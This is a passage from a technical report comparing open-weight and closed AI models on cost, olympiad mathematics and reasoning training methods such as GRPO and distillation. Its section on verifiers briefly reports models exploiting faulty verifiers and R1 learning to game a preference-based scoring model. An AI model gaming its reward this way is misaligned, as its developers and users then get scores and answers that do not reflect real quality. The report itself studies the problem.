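| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 50 | $1.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 51 | $1.73 |
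| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 52 | $2.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 53 | $3.26 |
| Kimi K3, low | 30 | $1.15 |
| Kimi K3, max | 44 | $2.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | $2.11 |

The usual comparison, between each model's best score, puts Kimi K3 9 points behind GPT-6 Astra. At $2.00 per task, Astra would score between 51 and 52, so the gap would be 7 to 8 points. At the cost of Kimi K3's low setting, the gap is about 18 points. Kimi K3 looks worst when the models are compared on the cost of reaching the same score, because Astra's cheapest setting beats Kimi K3's best score for less than half the money.

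Kimi K3.1 Pro reversed this result three months later. It scored higher than any setting of Astra and cost about a third less than Astra's maximum setting. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), it is Kimi K3 with further training, so Moonshot gained 11 points without a larger base model. The cost per task stayed almost the same because Moonshot cut its prices from $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 at launch to $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro. At the old prices, K3.1 Pro would have cost about $3.17 per task, nearly 60% more than Kimi K3.

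Astra was not the strongest closed model at the time, and K3.1 Pro ranked fourth overall. 송 (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree that K3.1 Pro cost 2.8 times less per task than Claude Opus 5.5 but was slower and gave longer answers. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with 87 million for the median model in its price class.

On office work, a model with low token prices could still be expensive to run. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 second, behind Claude Fable 5, on a private test of spreadsheets, presentations and similar tasks. Kimi K3 scored well above Claude Opus 4.8, but it cost more to run and took nearly an hour per task.

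The newest example is M4, from the Chinese company MiniMax. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M4 scored 47 at $1.74 per task, while K3.1 Pro got the same score at $3.68. M4's listed token prices are at least 2.5 times lower than K3.1 Pro's October prices. With the same token use, M4 would have cost at most $1.47 per task, so longer answers or inputs offset some of the saving. M4 may not count as an open-weight model yet, since Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists it as proprietary.

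K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 in October to 47 in December because the index had changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists several new tests, and K3.1 Pro's cost per task rose by about three quarters with them. Scores and costs are only comparable within one version of the index.

### Open models on very large budgets

Mathematical proofs suit very large inference budgets because a model can check and revise a proof many times before submitting it. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced the first gold-medal scores by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) (Reuters, *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition*, 2025). OpenAI's experimental system worked without tools in two 4.5-hour sessions. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like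 Humans?* Google's system got the same score.

DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 in late November 2025, a little over four months later, and reported a gold-level result on the same problems. It had trained the system to write proofs, grade them and check its own grading. At inference, the system could then generate many proofs, criticise them and improve the best ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a general reasoning model trained to think at greater length, reached the same level a few days later.

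OpenAI had not released its gold-medal system by then, and Google had given its own only to selected testers. The four months are therefore the gap between the companies' research, and DeepSeek's system was the first of its kind that ordinary users could get. But Huang and Yang had already reached the gold level by running publicly available models in a loop of checking and revision, so a determined user could have done the same. DeepSeek had an advantage over the July systems, because the problems and their solutions had been public for months.

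Nvidia removed that advantage by entering the 2026 olympiad officially. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters. Three versions of the model wrote 384 proofs for each problem, and two of them judged every proof eight times each. If no proof got full marks from all 16 judgments, the system revised the best ones and tried again, for up to eight rounds. Olympiad graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, a year after closed systems first won gold, though on a different set of problems.

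The run used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, it cost about $24,000, or $4,000 per problem, close to the cost per ARC puzzle in o3's most expensive run. The easiest problem took less than 12 GPU-hours, and the system had found all six of its submitted proofs after 1,464. Most of the remaining GPU-hours went to finishing rounds already under way.

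More of the same compute would have helped very little. All the submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes, and the remaining hours produced nothing better. Moshkov and colleagues continued the search for Problem 6 after the deadline. Another 890 GPU-hours produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. The proof for Problem 3 never improved. The olympiad graders gave the submitted proofs for these two problems one point each, about two points less in total than the judging models had given them.

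On a separate set of 30 problems, Moshkov and colleagues tested how best to spend the first round's budget. Doubling one version's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score from 135 to 139 out of 210. Spending about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by a second version instead raised it to 159. The second version could solve problems that the first could not, so an open-weight developer may get more from training several specialists than from running one model longer.

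Much smaller models have also reached this level on older problems. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (May 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model used extra inference compute to solve five of the six IMO 2025 problems, ten months after the closed systems did. A good result on one olympiad does not always carry over to other problems, though. Nvidia reported a gold-level IMO 2025 result for another 30-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, but gpt-oss-120b beat it on the third prize's problems at every number of attempts.

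In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, tested AI systems on ten problems from research mathematics. Each system had 24 hours, and 30 expert reviewers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The costs make a nearly cost-matched comparison possible:

| System | Correct answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 with supporting software | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |
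| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil, built on GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

At about $2,000, the closed system solved nine more problems than the Kimi K3 system. Astra alone solved seven problems for less than a fiftieth of what the Kimi K3 system cost, so a larger budget could not make up for the weaker model. Reviewers found the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, so it was at least seven months behind when Moonshot released the weights. The test included only one open-weight system, and different software might have done better. But Kimi K3 has done extremely well on olympiad problems, which suggests that the gap is much wider in research mathematics than in olympiad mathematics.

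### Who can supply the compute, and what stays closed

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, competition among hosts can push the price down towards the cost of running the model. Publishing the weights also helps a developer that is short of chips, because other hosts can serve the users it can't. MiniMax says it built M4 under compute constraints.

The largest open-weight models are hard to host. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that Moonshot divided Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters among 896 "experts", or parts of the network. Only 16 of these, with an estimated 50 billion parameters, process any one token. This keeps the computation per token low, but the chips still have to hold all the experts. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 H100 chips without counting the memory needed for users' text. A host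 can spread the cost of these chips over many simultaneous users, but a hospital with a few requests an hour cannot. gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, fits on a single H100.

The licence can also limit who hosts a model. *Kimi K3 took first place on frontend coding* reports that hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to Kimi K3. A laboratory has the weights it needs to run a thousand attempts on its own machines, but the companies best able to serve everyone else must first negotiate with Moonshot.

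Closed developers also keep the software around their models private, and this software can change scores considerably, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the 2026 IMO, both in their own developers' coding agents and in a common agent called AutoFyn. With AutoFyn, the open-weight GLM-5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both setups. But across both setups, none of the 18 runs with models below the frontier solved Problem 3.

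Outsiders can build and publish such software. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes an open system in which a model solves a problem, reviews its answer and revises it over several sessions. In OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, open-weight models trailed GPT-5.6 in most of the 2026 science olympiads. With the open system, Kimi K3 got full marks in mathematics, physics and informatics and nearly matched GPT-5.6 in chemistry. In each comparison, the models used the same software, though not necessarily at the same cost.

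A closed developer can also keep an advantage in how it serves models to users, because its combination of chips and serving code may not be public. Faster serving allows more attempts in the same time. Many teams in the third olympiad contest gained time with speculative decoding, a public technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

The developer of a closed model also decides how much inference outsiders can buy. In 2025, OpenAI did not sell access to the settings that won its IMO gold. Someone with a model's weights can generate as many samples as they can afford, or spend the money on training specialist versions, as Nvidia did.

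## Why reasoning training may be harder to copy than a base model

A large inference budget helps an open-weight developer only if its model reasons well enough to use it. Training a base model takes a great deal of text and computation, but the task is always to predict the next token. Reasoning training also takes problems with checkable answers, millions of attempts by the model, and a training process that stays stable as the model learns from them. OpenAI has kept its version of that process largely secret. DeepSeek published a method with R1 in January 2025, and other groups' attempts to reproduce it show which parts are hard.

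### DeepSeek's recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the V3 base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any examples of reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check and correct its own work. But the reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese.

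To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in stages:

1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the readable attempts with correct answers. People and the V3 model rewrote these in a more natural style, and DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate them.
2. The model practised on questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, again with 16 attempts per question and up to 32,768 tokens per attempt.
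3. A program scored each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. It gave extra reward for keeping to one language, but it did not judge whether the reasoning was sound.
4. GRPO, the training algorithm, made successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. DeepSeek repeated steps 2 to 4 many times.
5. The improved model wrote several answers to each question in a larger set. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work, and trained on all of them.
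6. In a last 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek mixed checkable problems with ordinary requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek measured the model after each stage. AlpacaEval, in the last column, covers general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| After the starting examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
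| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| After training on filtered answers | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was already within two points of R1 on AIME, which suggests that competition mathematics alone needs only a short training recipe. Training on the starting examples lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and the first round of reinforcement learning raised it by 15. The later stages mattered far more for programming and ordinary requests than for competition mathematics.

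DeepSeek's training method was also simpler than many people had expected. *On DeepSeek's r1* quotes Sasha Rush, a researcher who had listed four ways o1 might work, in order of difficulty. The easiest, which Rush called "Guess and Check", turned out to be enough. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual reasoning steps and searching a tree of partial solutions, and reported that neither worked.

### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

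A reward of 1 for a right answer means little by itself, because on an easy question almost every attempt gets one. GRPO therefore compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a model makes four attempts and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the right attempt and lowers that of the tokens in the other three. If three of the four had been right, each of those would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer result always has the larger advantage in absolute value.

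Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if it belongs to a mistake that the model later corrected. Training favors useful steps only over many attempts, because they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets them all wrong in 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). At a success rate of 0.1%, that rises to 98%. Questions the model gets right 99% of the time waste as much computation as those it gets right 1% of the time. A developer therefore needs questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and has to keep finding harder ones as it improves.

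### What the recipe left out

Eight weeks after R1's release, a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO* (2025). The team had applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, and scored 30 points on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 for reinforcement learning on the same base model, a difference of about five problems. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the ByteDance team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details. Its own changes more than closed the gap:

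| Change, added to those above | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that run into the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong attempts gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long attempts count for more | 42 |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The last change brought the largest gain, and it follows directly from the formula for the advantage. The first change helped because the team had been penalising any attempt that was cut off at the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. The measured gain from each change might have been different if the team had added them in another order. The final lead over DeepSeek is only about one problem.

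The second change raises the limit on how much one update may alter the model. GRPO normally stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach only 1.2% in one update, while one at 90% faces no real limit. Likely tokens therefore gain probability quickly and unlikely ones hardly at all, until the attempts in a group become nearly identical. The ByteDance team raised the upper limit to 0.28. A longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published later, reports that DeepSeek used 10 in R1's first round, which lets a 1% token rise to 11%. It also says that a low limit makes the model perform worse, so DeepSeek already knew about a problem that others had to discover.

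A second hidden setting is λ in PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains an extra network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, and λ controls how much of the actual reward reaches earlier tokens directly. At the usual value of 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.6% of the reward directly (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006) and otherwise depends on the network's predictions. In a chain of thought with thousands of tokens, most get almost none of it directly. DeepSeek found that PPO did much worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly as well at 1. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also settled on 1 in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. Someone who left λ at its default could easily have concluded that PPO itself did not work.

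With that setting, Hu and colleagues used plain PPO and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, their model beat DeepSeek's model of that size on AIME 2024, a set of 500 MATH problems and GPQA Diamond. They stress that this took a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 attempts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run also used 512 per step, Hu and colleagues generated about 1.6 times as many attempts in total.

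Published fixes do not always carry over to another model. The ByteDance team found that giving each attempt equal weight, whatever its length, made answers grow in an unhealthy way, so it gave each token equal weight instead. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that equal weight per token helped long reasoning develop at first, but answers then became too long, so they switched to equal weight per attempt. Both findings may be right for the model and stage of training concerned, so a team that copies either setting still has to test it.

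The missing details made DeepSeek's result harder to reproduce, but two groups matched it on the same base model within about ten weeks.

### Tasks and verifiers

An environment is a task and the software that lets a model attempt it and scores the result. *On DeepSeek's r1* quotes the writer 1a3orn, who noticed that the original R1 paper contained almost nothing about DeepSeek's environments. 1a3orn expected environments to matter as much over the next few years as datasets had over the previous three.

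The longer version of the paper fills in much of this. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and about 8,000 bugs from real software projects. Preparing them involved more than collecting questions. For instance, competitive programming sites do not publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated new ones. DeepSeek kept only the tests that correct solutions passed and that exposed wrong ones.

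Mathematics problems are fairly easy to find. Hu and colleagues assembled 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems, mainly from public collections. Training on a small academic set such as MATH alone soon stopped producing gains, but training on the larger, more varied set continued to improve results. The ByteDance team needed only 17,000 problems, but had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check without having to recognise the same formula in different notation. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the rewritten problem gave its form as k − m√n and required the value of k + m + n, which is 19.

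Both groups published their problems. So did Open-R1, a project that the AI company Hugging Face started in January 2025 to reproduce R1 in full. Hu and colleagues used the project's dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, which has probably been more useful to other developers than any of its models.

Outside mathematics, someone usually has to build the environments, and a published algorithm doesn't supply the labour for that. The commentator Teortaxes, also quoted in *On DeepSeek's r1*, thought DeepSeek might urgently need 1,000 more engineers, not necessarily geniuses, to create varied, checkable scenarios.

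Many tasks also lack a good verifier. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether they were correct. Hu and colleagues left out both proofs and multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek kept multiple-choice questions, although a model that guesses among four options gets full reward a quarter of the time, whatever its reasoning. For writing and other general requests, DeepSeek used scores from models trained on human preferences, but only in the last 400 steps of training, because with more steps R1 learned to exploit the scoring model instead of writing better answers.

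A verifier can also stop working as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, explains that a model can exploit a verifier's flaw only if it can produce an answer that triggers the flaw. Llama-3.1-8B was hard to train to cheat, even when researchers steered it towards cheating, whereas Qwen models of similar size were not. A developer whose model is approaching the frontier may therefore need better verifiers than those that worked for R1.

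Some of these limits have proved temporary. Ten months after leaving proofs out of R1's training, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which was trained both to write proofs and to grade them. But the proof verifier was a trained model, and such a model can score proofs too highly, as Nvidia's judging models did at the 2026 olympiad.

### Unstable training and slow attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, so a small error can feed back into later steps. *DAPO* warns that slight changes in data or settings can lead to very different results, and that carefully planned improvements often fail. Rewards on the training problems were also a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones, so the ByteDance team tracked several other measures, including the length and variety of the model's answers.

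Tang and colleagues ran into a software problem when training a trillion-parameter model. Developers usually generate the model's attempts with one program, built for speed, and update its weights with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If these probabilities differed by 0.01% on every token, always in the same direction, the probability of a 30,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 20 (1.0001³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 20). Real differences partly cancel out, but Tang and colleagues found that they grew during training until learning collapsed.

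Tang and colleagues made two main fixes. They corrected each update for the difference between the two programs and capped the correction so that no token could have an extreme effect. After the first round of training, they also collected the model's shortest correct answers, removed redundant parts and trained the original base model on what remained. The resulting model reasoned well without the accumulated errors, and they continued training from there. They describe their changes as "simple yet critical", which seems fair, since each takes only a few lines to describe and a very expensive run could fail without such changes.

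Even a stable run spends most of its time waiting for the model to write. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that, in training Ai2's Olmo 3 models, generating attempts took more time and energy than updating the weights. In a simple set-up, the whole batch has to wait for its longest attempt. This delay is tolerable for mathematics, but much worse for an agent that edits a program, runs it and tries again. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps had needed an hour for a software task, the run would have lasted 433 days. DeepSeek said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation was slow, and R1 was not much better than V3 in that area.

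One solution is to run generation and training at the same time. The algorithm then has to work with attempts from a slightly outdated version of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system in which machines around the world generated the attempts while trusted central computers updated the weights. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), from the same company, Prime Intellect, describes replacing the model's weights while attempts are still in progress. It also covers a shared hub of environments and sandboxes, the isolated computers in which a model can safely run code. A training step with 32 tasks and 16 attempts at each needs 512 sandboxes, and a failure in any of them can look like a failure by the model.

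This is ordinary engineering, and Prime Intellect's publications make it easier for the next team. But it takes people and time, and a developer that already runs millions of agent sessions has had more practice.

### How much the base model contributes

*Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on 500 MATH problems after training with random rewards, which were unrelated to whether its answers were right. It gained 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

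One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each of the 500 problems, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the difference between the two families and gives another reason for some of the gain. Qwen's base models score much worse when the question is in the official chat format, so training can raise their low starting score without improving their reasoning.

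A second explanation is that the limit on updates described earlier favours tokens that are already likely, so even random rewards may strengthen a model's existing habits. Qwen has a helpful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that random rewards mostly change how varied the model's answers are and provide no information about correctness. A third view is that the bias from the limit is too small to matter and that strong models in general, including some outside the Qwen family, can gain from random rewards. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

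The starting model clearly matters, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of one OLMo 2 model, saved at different points in its training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and they still learned differently. Luck in which attempts were rewarded cannot explain the difference, so it must come from what each version had already learned.

The ByteDance team and Hu and colleagues both started their replications from Qwen2.5-32B, so Alibaba's work accounts for part of their results. Their comparison with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model is still fair, because DeepSeek used the same base. But neither result shows that the recipe would work as well on a weaker base model. R1 also benefited from its base model, V3. DeepSeek says that V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written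 by OpenAI's models.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If the base model contributes so much, reinforcement learning may only bring out abilities it already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at the same problems. The trained models easily outperformed the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

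For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model solves only A.

A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. In a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and 24 of these had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six similarly hard AIME problems. Guessing is much less likely to work on the programming problems, where a program has to pass a full set of tests, and the base models overtook the reasoning-trained models there too.

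Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms and found almost no difference between them. With each one, the trained model's score with one attempt was 43 to 44 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. This seems to conflict with the 20 points that the ByteDance team gained by changing its algorithm. A likely reason is that Yue and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and limited answers to 8,192 tokens, so problems caused by very long answers were less likely to appear.

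Later work has partly confirmed these results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But longer training also produced modest gains in reasoning in models with enough room to improve.

New abilities are hard to reach because of how the advantage is calculated. If the model never solves a problem, all its attempts are wrong and training has nothing to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model produces no correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the difficulty but argues that a developer can get around it with a curriculum, in which easier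 problems prepare the model for harder ones.

A simple example shows why that could work. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem in about 6 of every million attempts (0.3¹⁰), so even 1,024 attempts give it less than a 1% chance. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 80%, it solves the long problem 11% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the full solution is new. It is uncertain whether practice on short problems transfers to long ones like this.

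Tang and colleagues report a similar sequence in their trillion-parameter model. Training first widened the range of problems the model could solve, then, over a longer period, made it more reliable within that range. Yue and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters and left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake its base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a middle position as the current consensus, in which training mostly makes the model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond its reach.

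If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable, then any group with a strong base model and enough checkable problems can train a reasoning model, and open weights provide the base model. But a weaker base model would then also limit the final result, and a better training recipe wouldn't make up for it. Yue and colleagues did find that training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning let it solve problems beyond its base model's range.

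### Copying the method and matching the result

Several well-informed people thought from the beginning that reasoning training was easy to copy. Second Thoughts quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called producing R1 from V3 "probably very cheap" and expected several companies to do the same, at least while the amounts of training were still small. The researcher Dan Hendrycks estimated that copying o1 takes a few months for a team that has the idea and knows to avoid dead ends such as tree search. DeepSeek tried tree search, so it had not learned everything from OpenAI's experience.

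Second Thoughts raises the question of why nobody had done reasoning training sooner if it was so easy. OpenAI had worked on the research behind o1 for years, and rumours about it had long circulated. Part of the answer must be that OpenAI removed the risk. As Sam Altman said at the time, it is relatively easy to copy something you know works and extremely hard to do something new. Other companies could have tried reinforcement learning in 2023, but they would not have known whether a bad result came from a bad idea or a bad setting for the parameter λ.

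The replications show that a lab can copy a training method and still get much weaker results. The ByteDance team's 32-billion-parameter model scored 50 on AIME 2024, which beat DeepSeek's model of the same size but was well below R1's 79.8. R1 had a 671-billion-parameter base model, and its training covered far more than competition mathematics. R1 likewise trailed o3. If OpenAI's Nat McAleese was right that o3 came from more of the training behind o1, DeepSeek already had the basic method in January 2025, but R1's Codeforces rating was about 700 points below o3's and it did far worse on the ARC puzzles.

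Fully open projects have come closer to matching models of their own size than to matching the frontier. Ai2 built its own base model for Olmo 3 and published the data from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents the 32-billion-parameter Think version as the strongest fully open reasoning model. That version narrows the gap with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 32B but does not close it, and it was trained on a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 also released a 7-billion-parameter version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so that others can study how the base model's data affects the results. Very few groups outside the large companies could run this experiment before, because they could not see the base model's training data.

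By July 2026, reinforcement learning from a base model, without human-written solutions, had worked at a much larger scale. Tang and colleagues, from Renmin University and Ant Group, reported results comparable to those of frontier models on seven mathematics benchmarks. Their trillion-parameter model learned from fewer attempts than a 104-billion-parameter version and reached a higher level, which fits the view that the same training works better on a better base model. The benchmarks covered only mathematics, though, where verifiers are best.

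The measured lags don't suggest that the first generation of reasoning models was harder to copy than base models. R1's lag was near the short end of the estimates for V3, an ordinary language model. Since then, open-weight developers have kept improving their models through further training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models have had less success on long tasks and on work that is hard to check, such as First Proof's research problems. This could be due to a shortage of training environments and weak verifiers, or to a weaker base model. No published experiment has separated these explanations.

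## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer without enough environments or good verifiers can take a shortcut by training its model on the reasoning of one that has already been through reinforcement learning. This method, called distillation, works well enough that American officials blame it for most of China's progress in catching up.

### How distillation works

The model that learns is the student and the stronger one is the teacher. In the usual procedure, a developer:

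1. collects problems, preferably ones that the student often fails
2. has the teacher answer them, and records its chain of thought if that is visible
3. removes or repairs the records with wrong answers
4. trains the student to predict each record token by token, as in pre-training.

For a problem x and a recorded response y₁, y₂, … y_T, the last step reduces

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token. A token to which the student gave 1% adds 4.6 to L, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1, so training mostly changes the places where the student would have written something else. A 5,000-token record offers 5,000 such corrections, while GRPO gets one score for a whole attempt. Distillation also works on problems that the student never solves, from which GRPO learns nothing.

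Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that distillation once meant matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Outsiders can rarely get those probabilities from a closed model, so they train on the text it generates.

A teacher can also write new tasks, clean data and grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington research institute. Much work outside mathematics lacks a verifier, and a teacher that grades can serve as one.

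Researchers disagree about how much the third step matters. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) found that students improved when the developer repaired the teacher's failures, for instance by giving the teacher the right answer and asking it to correct its reasoning. Giving the teacher the answer every time made students worse. But *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) tried many ways of filtering answers and found no significant benefit. Both results could be right, since discarding wrong answers also discards many of the hardest problems, while repairing the answers keeps those problems.

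### Experiments with visible reasoning

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1's training to train smaller open-weight models from the Qwen family. It also trained one of them, with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
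| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 percentage points, or about eight problems out of 30. ByteDance's improved reinforcement learning method reached only 50% with the same base model. The comparison excludes the cost of training R1, but a developer that distils someone else's model doesn't pay that cost.

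A student model can need surprisingly few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,000 questions, each paired with reasoning from a Google model, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised its AIME 2024 score from 8 problems to 15. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 16, while training on a random 1,000 raised it to only 11. A thousand examples are probably too few to teach a model mathematics, so the Qwen model likely already had most of the knowledge and learned to reason at length. The same examples might do little for a weaker base model.

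Guha and colleagues instead used 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Its teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which produced better students than R1 even though R1 scored higher on several of the benchmarks. A developer therefore doesn't always need the best model as a teacher.

### When the chain of thought is hidden

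OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the start, partly to stop competitors from training on it, and most closed developers now show only a summary or nothing. Final answers alone still teach something. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on questions with either bare answers or responses from three commercial models:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
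|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On school word problems, nearly all the gain came from the reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, bare answers provided most of the gain, and the commercial models added one to five points. The student may have been too small to follow the harder reasoning. Summaries generally fell between full reasoning and bare answers.

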